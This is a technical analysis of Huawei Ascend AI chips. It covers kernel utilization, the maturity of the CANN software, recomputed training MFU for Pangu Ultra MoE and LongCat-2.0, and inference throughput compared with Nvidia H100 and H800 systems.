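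Zuo's team compared its attention kernel with FlashMLA, DeepSeek's attention library, running on an Nvidia H800. FlashMLA reached 66.7% of the H800's peak compute and 89.6% of its peak memory bandwidth, only slightly better than the Ascend figures. At similar utilization, the H800 still computes faster. It has the same logic as the H100, so 66.7% of its peak is about 660 TFLOPS, while a whole 910C at 65.4% delivers 492 TFLOPS. Achieved memory bandwidth is closer, at about 3.0 TB/s for the H800 and 2.7 TB/s for the 910C.

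The communication tests covered the two steps that expert parallelism adds to each layer. "Dispatch" sends tokens to the chips that hold their experts, and "combine" brings the results back. Zuo's team used a batch of 128 per die on the Ascend and 128 per whole chip on the H800. The H800 figures come from DeepEP, DeepSeek's communication library.

| Step and hardware | Time, 8 participants | Time, 256 participants | Bandwidth, 256 participants |
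|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch, Ascend | 116 µs | 152 µs | 54 GB/s |
| Dispatch, H800 | 163 µs | 194 µs | 39 GB/s |
| Combine, Ascend | 118 µs | 149 µs | 103 GB/s |
| Combine, H800 | 318 µs | 360 µs | 40 GB/s |

Ascend is faster throughout, but the H800s communicated over a conventional network between servers, so the test compares networks as much as chips. Multiplying time by bandwidth shows that combine moves nearly twice as much data as dispatch. If bandwidth is the limit, combine should take nearly twice as long, and on the H800 it does. On the Ascend, both steps take about 150 microseconds, so something other than bandwidth must be slowing dispatch, which uses only 28% of the die's 196 GB/s link. Zuo's team attributes the falling bandwidth at large scale to its current implementation and leaves the fix to later work.

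Hardware alone can also cause low utilization. When Xue's team multiplied a matrix by a single vector in 32-bit format, the chips reached 0.7 to 1.5 TFLOPS, less than 0.5% of the 910C's 16-bit peak. This operation performs about one calculation for every two bytes it reads, so memory running at 1.6 TB/s can support only about 0.8 TFLOPS. Data already in on-chip memory explains the higher results.

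Gao's team at Huawei calculated the shortest possible running time for each of 1,060 kernel test cases on a 910B2, one of the 910B models. Data movement set the limit in 63% of them, vector arithmetic in 26% and cube arithmetic in only 11%. These percentages count test cases rather than running time, and a few large multiplications can take most of the time in a real model. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that matrix multiplication took 56% of the computing time when training a small language model on H100s.

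In October 2026, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis published Shan and Patel's tests of memory delay on the newer 950PR. The tests used a chain of reads in which each result gave the address of the next, so the chip couldn't overlap them. A read took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 blocks of work running at once. It took 182 with 56 blocks and 391 with 64. The chip they tested has 56 vector cores, so the last eight blocks probably had to wait for a second round. A kernel that split its work into 64 equal pieces would use only 57% of the core time. The cores also fell into two groups with different delays to the same addresses, which matches the chip's two dies. These results help programmers place work and data, but they can't be converted into TFLOPS.

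### The software and its programming model

CANN, which Huawei first released in 2018, connects AI programs to the chip. It has a driver, a runtime that manages memory and launches kernels, and libraries of ready-made kernels and communication routines. A compiler called the graph engine analyzes a whole model and merges operations where it can. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that Huawei began releasing CANN as open source in August 2025.

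Most developers work in a framework above this layer. Huawei designed its own framework, MindSpore, around Ascend. PyTorch, the usual choice elsewhere, runs on Ascend through an adapter named torch_npu, and TensorFlow has a similar adapter. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for serving models, runs on Ascend through a separate plug-in. According to Shan, Quilici and Chen, the remaining hardware work in the main vLLM project's plan for DeepSeek V4 concerned Nvidia and AMD chips.

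Below the frameworks, the 910B and 910C use the SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) programming model. Each instruction operates on a whole row of numbers, and the programmer arranges the data to suit it. CUDA programmers are used to SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), in which they write the steps for one item and the hardware runs many copies, switching to others when some are waiting for memory. SIMT suits irregular work, such as collecting scattered entries from a table.

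The 950 supports both models. This should make CUDA kernels easier to adapt, although the cube units still need their data in blocks. The 950 also has a separate engine for communication between chips, so the cores can keep calculating while data moves.

### Moving a program from Nvidia

A PyTorch program that uses only standard operations needs few changes to run on Ascend. The developer installs the adapter and replaces the calls that name Nvidia hardware, and CANN supplies the kernels. Huawei's engineers describe this kind of porting as "almost friction-free".

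Programs with their own CUDA kernels are much harder to move to Ascend. A CUDA kernel divides its work among groups of threads with a shared memory, while an Ascend kernel divides it among cores with several separate buffers. Xue and colleagues found that efficient Ascend versions often needed a new structure rather than a line-by-line translation. Developers of large models write many custom kernels because standard ones run inefficiently on new model designs.

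Several things can go wrong along the way:

- **An operation is missing.** Ascend has no ready-made kernel for singular value decomposition, a standard technique for simplifying a matrix. Xue's team had to divide the job between the Ascend and an ordinary processor.
- **The numbers drift.** In the same program, rounding errors could stop the calculation from converging. The team fixed this by repeating one step two or three times.
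- **The format is missing.** The 910C's lack of FP8 is why Huawei's engineers had to convert DeepSeek-R1 to INT8.
- **The program runs, but very slowly.** A framework may replace a missing kernel with a generic one. When DeepSeek V4 came out in April 2026, AMD's MI355X produced only one or two tokens a second for each user. Within 26 days AMD's engineers had raised throughput more than 100-fold on the same chip, mostly by replacing generic kernels.
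- **The program runs and gives wrong answers.** Nvidia's own TensorRT-LLM serving software did this with V4. Its engineers had removed a check on the model's dimensions without adding support for the new size.

Shan and colleagues report the AMD and Nvidia cases, which show that these problems aren't unique to Huawei. But Huawei has less existing code to draw on, which also affects AI systems that write kernels. Gao's team cites a test in which leading models produced correct Ascend kernels only 11% of the time. A method for storing and reusing past experience raised the figure to 83%.

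### DeepSeek's failed run and its later releases

The best-known porting failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Epoch takes the failed training run as a sign that CANN is immature. That is plausible, but the account of the failure gives no technical cause. Large training runs can also fail because of faulty chips, an unreliable network or small numerical errors that build up over weeks. A kernel test lasting less than a second would reveal almost none of these problems, so a system can do well on kernel tests and still fail at a large training run.

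Inference has gone better. Shan and colleagues found that Huawei's and Nvidia's software were the only two systems that worked properly with V4 on the day of its release. When V3 and R1 came out, only Nvidia's had worked. DeepSeek has also run part of its official V4 service on Huawei chips since the release.

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published Ascend support for six software projects, five of them its own. Those five include DeepGEMM, for matrix multiplication, and FlashMLA and DeepEP, the two libraries that supplied the H800 side of Huawei's comparisons. The sixth is TileLang, a language for writing kernels, which a separate group, tile-ai, develops. Other developers who run DeepSeek's models can now start from DeepSeek's Ascend code. Shan and Patel expect the company to rely mainly on Huawei's software by 2028, or even 2027, though the release doesn't show that DeepSeek can train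 a leading model on Ascend.

### Is CANN mature?

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis reach opposite conclusions about Huawei's software, but they rely on different evidence.

| | Epoch AI | Shan and Patel (SemiAnalysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | CANN "remains years behind CUDA" | The ecosystem is "already mature and well developed" |
| Users | Chinese AI developers in general | DeepSeek, working with Huawei |
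| Chips | The Ascend line as a whole | Mainly the 950 |
| Workloads | All AI work, with a failed training run as the main example | DeepSeek's kernels and the serving of its models |

Both can be right about different cases. DeepSeek has some of the best kernel programmers in the industry and direct help from Huawei. A company with an unusual model and no such help will have more difficulty. Epoch also notes that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it, though the reason may be its faster chips as much as its software.

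The two disagree about how far DeepSeek's success will carry over to others. Epoch expects CANN to improve as Chinese developers use it heavily, but thinks this process is at an early stage. Shan and Patel think the foundations are already in place.

He et al. provide a rough measure of how much speed is lost by using the standard software. They had AI agents write a new training program for the same one-billion-parameter model on two chips of each type. The new program was 4.7% faster than Nvidia's standard Megatron-LM on H100s, and 15.5% faster than Huawei's equivalent, MindSpeed, on Ascend 910s. Huawei's software left about three times as much room for improvement, at least for one small model, but 15.5% is a modest loss for software that is supposedly years behind. Much of CANN's disadvantage may lie in the time it takes to get a new program working, which benchmarks of finished code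 don't measure.

An analyst can therefore assume utilization close to Nvidia's for the large kernels that Huawei and DeepSeek have tuned, but that assumption is too generous for other programs that no one has measured.

### Telling a hardware limit from a software limit

Gao and colleagues' method for grading kernels can also test published benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark multiplies a 4,096 × 4,096 FP16 matrix by a single vector on one 910C die, with a reported time of 25 microseconds. That works out to 1.3 TFLOPS, or 0.4% of the die's peak.

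1. **Pin down the case.** Record the shape, the number format, the software version, and whether the result covers a die or a package. Versions matter because Xue's team used CANN 8.0, while Huawei recommends 9.0 or later for its own benchmark.

2. **Calculate the shortest possible time.** Apply the roofline rule to times instead of speeds. Here the arithmetic needs 0.09 microseconds at peak throughput and the memory needs 21 at full bandwidth, so the limit is 21 microseconds. For kernels with a lot of vector work or movement between buffers, calculate those times as well.

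3. **Check the timing.** The tester should warm up the chip until its clock speed settles, measure time on the chip itself, and clear the L2 cache between runs. This matrix occupies only 34 MB, so it fits in L2. If it stays there, the kernel can appear to beat the memory limit.

4. **Compare the two times.** The example kernel achieves 21 ÷ 25 = 84% of what the hardware allows, despite its tiny share of the peak. Better software could save at most 4 microseconds. If the kernel had taken 100 microseconds, most of that time would need another explanation.

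5. **Change the software and keep the chip.** Try a newer version of CANN, another library or a different block size. If the kernel speeds up, the earlier software was at least part of the limit. If it doesn't, the cause remains open, because every version tried may share the same weakness.

6. **Change the workload and keep the software.** A large gain from padding rows to a multiple of 512 bytes points to poor handling of the original shape. If halving the data barely changes the time, a fixed delay is the likely cause, as in Huawei's dispatch test. Faster memory or links would then help very little.

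## Checking reported training utilization

In a training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results and wait for the slowest one, which causes delays that a kernel test leaves out. Huawei reports an MFU of 30.0% for a run on about 6,000 Ascend chips, and outside analysts have used that figure in their own estimates. But the training speed Huawei published alongside it implies a lower MFU.

### Recomputing an MFU claim

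The check needs five numbers: tokens per second, active parameters, attention operations, the number of chips and the peak throughput of each. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, whose cost depends on the length of the text. He and colleagues count every operation separately, and for a standard model their attention term comes to:

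attention operations per token = 6 × layers × heads × head size × sequence length

Adding this to the usual rule gives:

MFU = (6 × active parameters + attention operations) × tokens per second ÷ (number of chips × peak per chip)

Attention takes up a larger share of the arithmetic when models are small and sequences are long. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, it makes up 26.5% of the arithmetic in a 130-million-parameter model that He's team trained on Ascend chips, but only 6.4% in an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained on H100s. Sequences four times as long would need four times as much attention work per token. The formula also excludes comparisons with later tokens, which the model never uses. Counting them would double the attention term.

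Counting recomputation can inflate MFU by up to a third. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. MFU should leave out the repeated arithmetic, even though the chips perform it, because the model requires it only once. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, a count that includes the repeat has eight operations per parameter instead of six.

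Mistakes in the denominator can be larger. Using the slowest 910B's peak of 280 TFLOPS instead of the fastest's 400 raises the calculated MFU by 43%. Confusing a 910C's dies with packages, or an 8-bit peak with a 16-bit one, changes it by a factor of two.

### Pangu Ultra MoE

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (Pangu Team, 2025) describes how Huawei trained its 718-billion-parameter model, which uses 39 billion parameters for each token. After tuning, about 6,000 Ascend NPUs processed 1.46 million tokens a second, at a reported MFU of 30.0%. Before tuning, about 4,000 NPUs processed 0.61 million, at 18.9%. Huawei designed the model using a simulation of the 910B, so the NPUs were probably 910Bs.

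By the six-operations rule, the tuned run performed 6 × 39 billion × 1.46 million operations a second, or 342 PFLOPS. That is about 57 TFLOPS per chip, which is 20% of peak for the slowest 910B and 14% for the fastest. A utilization of 30% would require a peak of only 190 TFLOPS.

The calculation so far uses a rounded chip count and leaves out attention. Other details in the team's account help correct both. Each copy of the model occupies 8 × 16 = 128 chips, so the total must be a multiple of 128. The most likely total is 6,144, enough for 48 copies.

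The sequence length takes more work to derive. The team divided the model's layers among 16 groups of chips, and each small batch of data passes through the groups in order. Some groups sit idle at the start and end of each step, while the pipeline fills and empties. With m batches per step, the idle share is 15 ÷ (m + 15). The team reports an idle share of 18.98% for a conventional schedule, which implies that m is 64. Its improved schedule gives each group two smaller sections of the model, which changes the formula to 15 ÷ (2 × 64 + 15). The result is 10.49%, the same as the team's reported figure.

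Each small batch holds two sequences, so a full step covers 48 × 64 × 2 = 6,144 sequences. The step took 17.20 seconds, long enough for the cluster to process about 25.1 million tokens. That is about 4,090 tokens per sequence, so the sequence length was probably 4,096.

Pangu Ultra MoE has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each, and it shares DeepSeek-V3's attention design. If its heads also have the same dimensions as DeepSeek-V3's, their average size is 160, and attention adds 6 × 61 × 128 × 160 × 4,096 = 31 billion operations per token to the 234 billion from the parameters.

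| Operations counted | Billions per token | TFLOPS per chip | MFU at a peak of 280 | MFU at a peak of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 234 | 56 | 19.9% | 13.9% |
| Parameters and attention (the standard count) | 265 | 63 | 22.5% | 15.7% |
| As above, with comparisons to later tokens | 295 | 70 | 25.1% | 17.5% |
| Standard count, with the whole forward pass repeated | 353 | 84 | 30.0% | 21.0% |

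On the standard definition, the published speed implies an MFU between about 16% and 22%, depending on the version of the 910B, rather than the reported 30.0%. The last row reaches 30.0%, so the team may have counted recomputation and assumed a peak of 280 TFLOPS. But the tuned run recomputed only selected operations, and other combinations of assumptions also come close to 30%, so the match may be a coincidence.

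Another omission, the extra layer that learns to predict one more token ahead, is too small to explain the gap. That layer, the output stage and the error calculation together take only about 2.5 times as long as one of the model's 61 ordinary layers.

The improvement from tuning is more reliable than either MFU figure. If the earlier run used 4,096 chips, the six-operations rule gives a peak of about 185 TFLOPS per chip for both runs, so the team probably calculated MFU the same way both times. Speed per chip rose from 149 to 238 tokens a second, or 60%, which agrees with the 59% rise in reported MFU.

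The delivered 63 TFLOPS per chip is therefore a better starting point for estimating other runs than the 30% utilization figure. Multiplying 30% by a peak of 400 TFLOPS gives 120 TFLOPS, almost twice what the chips achieved.

### How the tuning worked

The Pangu Team measured the cumulative gain from four groups of changes. The MFU column below applies those gains to the original 18.9%, so it uses the team's counting method.

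| Change | Cumulative gain | MFU as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 18.9% |
| Selective recomputation and swapping | 15.8% | 21.9% |
| Overlapping communication with calculation | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| Fewer delays from the host processors | 49.2% | 28.2% |
| Fused operations | 58.7% | 30.0% |

At first, the software saved memory by recomputing entire layers. The team switched to recomputing only the operations that free the most memory for the least extra work, and moved some other data to the servers' ordinary memory until the chips needed it again. It then rescheduled the work so that chips could calculate on one batch while exchanging data for another. As a result, 95% of the communication time for the expert layers overlapped with calculation.

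The biggest single improvement came from reducing delays on the host processors, the ordinary processors that send operations to the NPUs. When they fall behind, the NPUs sit idle, and a delay on one server can hold up the whole cluster. The engineers removed points where the hosts and NPUs had to wait for each other, tied processes to fixed cores and let the hosts queue operations in advance. Finally, they merged some short operations into single kernels, which reduced memory traffic and launch delays.

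The team also moved busy experts between chips as the workload changed, so that no chip had far more tokens than the others. They credit this with a 10% relative gain in MFU, which the table doesn't list separately.

All of these changes were in software. A customer running the same model without them would be closer to the starting point of 39 TFLOPS per chip by the standard count. Huawei also benefited from designing the model for the chip. The team simulated about 10,000 configurations and chose one of the fastest, with matrix dimensions that divide evenly into the cube unit's 16×16 blocks. A model designed for Nvidia hardware may run less efficiently on the same cluster.

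### Comparing with Nvidia runs

Mixture-of-experts models usually have a lower MFU than dense ones, whoever makes the chip. In tests by He and colleagues on eight H100s, Nvidia's Megatron-LM reached 48.7% with a dense 8-billion-parameter model, but only 23.5% with a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. The researchers' own tuned software raised these to 51.2% and 27.6%. A dense model's MFU is therefore a poor benchmark for that of Pangu Ultra MoE.

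The same team's results for a one-billion-parameter model allow a closer comparison between chips. Their tuned software reached 50.8% utilization on two H100s and 46.4% on two Ascend 910s. At those rates, an H100 delivers about 502 TFLOPS, and an Ascend with a peak of 400 TFLOPS would deliver 186. The H100 would therefore be 2.7 times as fast, even though the utilization percentages are close.

MFU also tends to fall as a cluster grows. Huawei's MindSpeed trained this model at 40.2% MFU on two Ascend chips and 33.6% on 32. He and colleagues could not confirm that MindSpeed counts operations the way their own software does, so comparisons between the two may not be accurate to a tenth of a percentage point.

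A faster chip often has a lower MFU because the rest of the system doesn't speed up with it. Suppose a training step needs 60 milliseconds of arithmetic at peak speed and 40 milliseconds of waiting for data, so the MFU is 60%. A chip with four times the peak speed but the same network needs 15 milliseconds of arithmetic and still waits 40 milliseconds for data. Its MFU is 27%, but it finishes the step in 55 milliseconds instead of 100.

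For example, according to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, and its main training stage covered 23.8 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, that stage required 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At the speed of the tuned Pangu run, 6,144 Ascend chips would need 113 days to complete it. The same number of Nvidia B200s would need 14 days, assuming an MFU of only 20% in a 16-bit format. At that MFU, each B200 would deliver at least 450 TFLOPS, more than the fastest 910B could deliver at 100% MFU.

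### LongCat-2.0

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has trained a model called LongCat-2.0 on a much larger domestic cluster. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* puts the cluster at more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. According to Meituan's model page, *LongCat-2.0*, the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses about 48 billion of them for each token and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens.

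Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, examined whether such a run was plausible and estimated how long it took. Their estimate mixes Meituan's disclosures with assumptions:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | About 48 billion | Disclosed by Meituan |
| Training tokens | More than 35 trillion | Disclosed by Meituan |
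| Accelerators | More than 50,000 | Disclosed by Meituan |
| Total operations | About 1.0 × 10^25 | Calculated with the six-operations rule |
| Chip | 910B or similar | Inferred from its memory size |
| MFU | 30% | Borrowed from Pangu Ultra MoE |
| Availability | 40% to 75% | Assumed |
| Duration | About 33 days | Calculated from the values above |

The estimate of total operations is fairly reliable. LongCat-2.0 uses between 33 and 56 billion parameters depending on the token, but the calculation needs only the average number. Meituan's previous model also varied its computation by token. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes "zero-computation experts", which let the model do less arithmetic for less important tokens.

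Meituan hasn't named the chip, so it is harder to establish. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a second-hand summary of Meituan's technical account, notes that Meituan acknowledged HCCL, Huawei's communication library, which makes Ascend likely. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham favour the 910B, because Meituan described an accelerator with less memory than the H800's 80 GB, while a 910C has 128 GB. xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that others have inferred a 910C, partly from a figure of 64 GB per die.

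The memory size doesn't show which chip Meituan used, because Huawei's software counts each 910C die as a separate processor. The cluster layout is a better clue. Meituan grouped its servers into "superpods" of up to 48 machines with fast internal links, which it credits with raising training throughput by about 30%. A CloudMatrix 384 also has 48 servers, each with eight 910C chips. The 910C therefore seems more likely, though another system could have the same number of servers.

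If Meituan used the 910C, its "50,000 accelerators" could be packages or dies. They would fill 130 CloudMatrix systems if they are packages, or 65 if they are dies. Huawei had delivered more than 300 systems by September 2025, so either is possible.

### Failures and availability

The Pangu Team calculated its speed from steps that ran without interruption, so the figure excludes time lost to failures. That time can be a much larger share of the total on a cluster eight times as large. Suppose each chip, together with its cables and its share of the server, fails once every 50,000 hours, or almost six years. A cluster of 6,144 chips then has a failure about every eight hours. If the operators lose 15 minutes each time to finding the fault, restarting and repeating work, availability is 97%. A cluster of 50,000 chips has a failure every hour, so its availability is 75% if each failure takes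 15 minutes and 40% if each takes 36.

These failure rates are illustrative, but they show what the 40% to 75% range for LongCat-2.0 would mean in practice. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assumed that range rather than measuring it. Meituan hasn't disclosed its failure rate or how much time it lost to recovery.

Meituan does describe its precautions. According to Tabbit, the software automatically finds faults, routes traffic around them and returns repaired links to use only after a stress test. It also checks for flipped bits, which can corrupt a calculation without stopping it. Meituan made its operations deterministic, so the same input always gives exactly the same result. If a repeated calculation gives a different answer, engineers know an error has occurred.

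Tabbit also lists a failure rate reduction of more than 70%, while Tech Buzz China and Cunningham attribute a 70% cut in daily failures to Huawei. Neither gives a starting rate. In the example above, 70% fewer failures would raise availability from 40% to 82%, or from 75% to 92.5%, so the percentage alone can't narrow the estimate.

Meituan reports that training finished with no rollbacks and no irrecoverable spikes in the model's error. A rollback discards a stretch of training and returns to an earlier copy of the model, usually because learning has gone wrong. Chips may still have failed and paused the run many times. Completing the run is nevertheless significant because DeepSeek tried and failed to train R2 on Ascend. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham place the resulting model near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in outside benchmarks, so any undetected hardware errors did not ruin it.

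### How long LongCat-2.0 took

A duration of 33 days means that each accelerator delivered about 70 TFLOPS, averaged over the whole run. That is consistent with a peak of 400 TFLOPS, 30% utilization and 58% availability, near the middle of the assumed range. But Pangu's chips delivered only 56 TFLOPS while running, counted by the same six-operations rule, rather than the 120 that this calculation assumes. Using the measured speed roughly doubles the duration:

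| Speed while running | Duration at 75% availability | Duration at 40% availability |
|---|---|---|
| 120 TFLOPS (30% of 400) | 26 days | 49 days |
| 56 TFLOPS (from Pangu's tokens per second) | 56 days | 105 days |

According to Tabbit's summary, the actual duration was "more than a month". If that means 30 to 60 days, each of the 50,000 accelerators averaged 39 to 78 TFLOPS, including all stoppages. The lower half of the table therefore requires high availability, unless LongCat-2.0 ran faster per accelerator than Pangu Ultra MoE.

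The share of the peak this represents depends on the chip. After accounting for both utilization and availability, it is 10% to 19% for the fastest 910B and 10% to 21% for a single 910C die, so confusing those two makes little difference. If Meituan counted whole 910C packages, the share is only 5% to 10%.

Meituan's model page puts the training at "millions of accelerator-hours", which fits poorly with the company's other figures, because 50,000 accelerators running for 30 days accumulate 36 million. If the total were below 10 million hours, the run would have lasted less than nine days. Meituan probably meant tens of millions, and an analyst should not use the phrase to calculate utilization.

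These durations cover only the final training run. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that this run may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model, because developers also test designs and datasets, train smaller versions and refine the finished model. A developer therefore needs a cluster for much longer than the 33 days.

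## Comparing inference throughput

Vendors usually quote serving speed in tokens per second per chip. In one series of tests by Huawei's engineers, a 910C running DeepSeek-R1 generated from 538 to 2,733 tokens a second, depending on how long the conversations were and how fast each user's answer had to appear. A comparison with an Nvidia chip therefore means little unless both tests used similar conditions.

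### Eight conditions to match

Most of the examples below come from Zuo and colleagues.

| Condition | Example of the difference it makes |
|---|---|
| Model | The same Ascend fleet could process 3.5 times as many tokens with DeepSeek V4 Flash as with the larger V4 Pro, in a model by Tech Buzz China and Cunningham |
| Number format | A 910C's peak is twice as high in INT8 as at 16 bits |
| Prompt and output length | 2,733 tokens/s with 1,024 in and 1,024 out, but 1,943 with 4,096 in and 256 out |
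| TPOT limit | 1,943 tokens/s under 50 ms, but 538 under 15 ms |
| Cache hits | DeepSeek's H800s took in 9,213 prompt tokens/s counting cached text, but 4,026 without it |
| Multi-token prediction | 6% to 49% more decode throughput |
| Chips counted | 1,943 tokens/s per decode chip, but 1,214 if the total also includes the prefill chips |
| Software date | B200 output rose about 1.7 times in six weeks on the same hardware, according to Shan and colleagues |

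The TPOT limit matters so much because it determines how many users can share a chip:

decode tokens per second per chip = users per chip ÷ TPOT

With 96 users and a TPOT of 49.4 milliseconds, a 910C generates 1,943 tokens a second. To get TPOT below 15 milliseconds, the engineers had to cut the number of users to eight. Each user then received 67 tokens a second instead of 20, but the chip's total output fell by 72%. Shorter conversations raise total output because they need less memory for the KV cache, which lets the chip serve more users at once.

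Multi-token prediction lets a model produce more than one token per decode step. The model drafts an extra token and checks it in the next step. If it accepts 70% of its drafts, each step produces 1.7 tokens on average. Each step also takes longer, because the chip processes two tokens for each user. In Huawei's test with 96 users, the time per layer rose by 44%, so the net gain was about 18% (1.7 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 1.18).

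The acceptance rate depends on the text, and a benchmark can assume a favourable rate. According to Shan and colleagues, Huawei's CANN team avoided this problem for DeepSeek V4 by publishing the time per decode step. Users can divide that time by the number of tokens per step in their own work to get the time per token.

Cache hits can distort results even more. When a new prompt begins with text that the system has already processed, it can load the stored KV cache and skip most of the prefill work. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published live figures for its V4.1 Flash service on Ascend 950 chips. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports an average prompt of about 98,000 tokens and a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first output token. Processing 98,000 new tokens in that time would require a speed of about 354,000 tokens a second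 for a single request. Most of the text was probably already in the cache, so these figures can't be converted into prefill speed.

### Huawei's DeepSeek-R1 tests

Zuo and colleagues used 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix system. They assigned 96 to prefill, in six groups of 16, and the other 160 to decode as a single group. The servers' ordinary memory held a shared cache. The decode group held R1's 256 experts, 32 copies of the expert that every token uses, and 32 extra copies of busy experts to spread the load.

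"Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384" compares its results with published figures for two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the H800. The H100 figures came from SGLang, an open-source serving engine. DeepSeek supplied two sets of H800 figures, one from a profiling run and one from its production service.

| System | Prefill, tokens/s per chip | Decode, tokens/s per chip | TPOT, ms | Users per chip |
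|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 | 49.4 | 96 |
| 910C, perfectly balanced experts | 6,688 | – | – | – |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 | 55.6 | 128 |
| H100, SGLang, perfectly balanced experts | 7,417 | – | – | – |
| H800, profiling run | 7,839 | 2,325 | 50.2 | 128 |
| H800, production | 4,026 | 1,850 | 50.0 | – |

Huawei's headline prefill figure of 6,688 is a projection that assumes tokens divide evenly among the experts, which rarely happens with real text. The system actually reached 5,655, or 15% less. The fair comparisons are between that result and SGLang's 6,288, and between the projected 6,688 and SGLang's projection of 7,417. Zuo's team thinks the H800 profiling run may also reflect nearly ideal balance.

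The decode tests of the 910C and H100 are fairly well matched. Both used an assumed acceptance rate of 70% for drafted tokens, and their conversation lengths were similar, at 4,096 and 4,000 tokens. But the H100 exceeded the 50-millisecond limit and would have needed fewer users per chip to meet it. The H800 production figure is the weakest baseline because it averages over real traffic, with longer conversations and uneven demand, so the 910C's 5% lead over it in decode is weak evidence of how the chips compare.

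The H800 and H100 figures are for FP8, while the 910C ran R1 in INT8. The INT8 version scored lower than DeepSeek's official service on 11 of 16 benchmarks and higher on five, but its average was 0.1 points higher. The largest drop was 0.7 points, on a test of factual knowledge in Chinese. The engineers ran two mathematics contests 32 times each to reduce the effect of chance. None of the 16 benchmarks tests recall from very long documents, where small errors in a compressed model might matter more.

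An analyst can combine prefill and decode by calculating the chip time that one request needs. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens and an answer of 1,024:

- 910C: 4,096 ÷ 5,655 + 1,024 ÷ 1,943 = 1.25 chip-seconds
- H100: 4,096 ÷ 6,288 + 1,024 ÷ 2,172 = 1.12 chip-seconds

On this request, a 910C has about 90% of an H100's throughput. This assumes the operator divides the chips between prefill and decode to suit the traffic. Huawei's split of 96 prefill chips and 160 decode chips suits answers of about 2,350 tokens. With the 256-token answers used in the decode test, the prefill chips could not supply requests fast enough, and most of the decode capacity would be idle.

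### Testing the efficiency claim

Zuo's team claims that CloudMatrix is more efficient than either Nvidia system. They divided tokens per second by each chip's peak 8-bit throughput, which is about 1,504 TFLOPS for the 910C in INT8 and 1,979 for the Nvidia chips in FP8. The 910C gets 4.45 tokens per second per TFLOPS in prefill, using the projected speed, and 1.29 in decode.

Dividing throughput by other quantities changes the ranking. The table shows the 910C's result as a multiple of each Nvidia result, using memory bandwidths of 3.2 TB/s for the 910C and 3.35 TB/s for both Nvidia chips.

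| Test | Per TFLOPS | Per chip | Per TB/s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, against H100 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Prefill with balanced experts, against H100 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Prefill with balanced experts, against H800 profiling run | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Decode, against H100 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Decode, against H800 profiling run | 1.10 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

In every row, the 910C leads per TFLOPS but trails on the other two measures. It leads on all three against H800 production, but the conditions for that baseline are the least comparable.

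Tokens per second per TFLOPS is a form of MFU. R1 performs about 74 billion operations per token, two for each of its 37 billion active parameters, so multiplying this metric by 0.074 gives the utilization, excluding attention. In the ordinary prefill test, the result is 28% for the 910C and 24% for the H100. Huawei's claim is correct in the sense that its system uses a larger share of its peak compute, which is lower than the H100's. Press coverage turned this into a claim about speed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* reported that CloudMatrix had outpaced the H800 and the H100.

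A chip can score high per TFLOPS and still have very low output, just as a slower chip often has a higher MFU in training. In an extreme case from TMTPost's December 2026 article *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* ("5.7 times apart in hardware, only 2.7 times in tests"), one card had 17.9% of another's arithmetic throughput and reached 36.9% of its measured speed. By Huawei's measure, the slower card would be twice as efficient. The gap also grew with load, from 7% with eight users to 64% with 256.

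The measure is still useful for estimating the serving capacity of a stock of chips. A 910C counts as 0.76 H100-equivalents by peak throughput, but it did about 0.9 of an H100's work in these tests. Counting only peak throughput would understate the 910C's serving capacity by roughly 15%, at least for this model with 2025 software.

### Huawei's later tests

*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), by Huawei Cloud's xDeepServe Team, reports that a newer serving system decodes 2,400 tokens a second per 910C at a TPOT of about 50 milliseconds. That is 24% more than the 1,943 tokens a second in the earlier tests.

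The conditions account for most of the increase. The team used prompts of 2,000 tokens and answers of the same length, so the average conversation was about 3,000 tokens long during decode. The model also accepted 90% of its drafted tokens rather than 70%. Each step took 95 milliseconds, including a short scheduling delay, and produced 1.9 tokens. At 70% acceptance, it would have produced only 1.7:

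- Throughput: 2,400 × 1.7 ÷ 1.9 = 2,147 tokens a second
- TPOT: 95 ÷ 1.7 = 56 milliseconds

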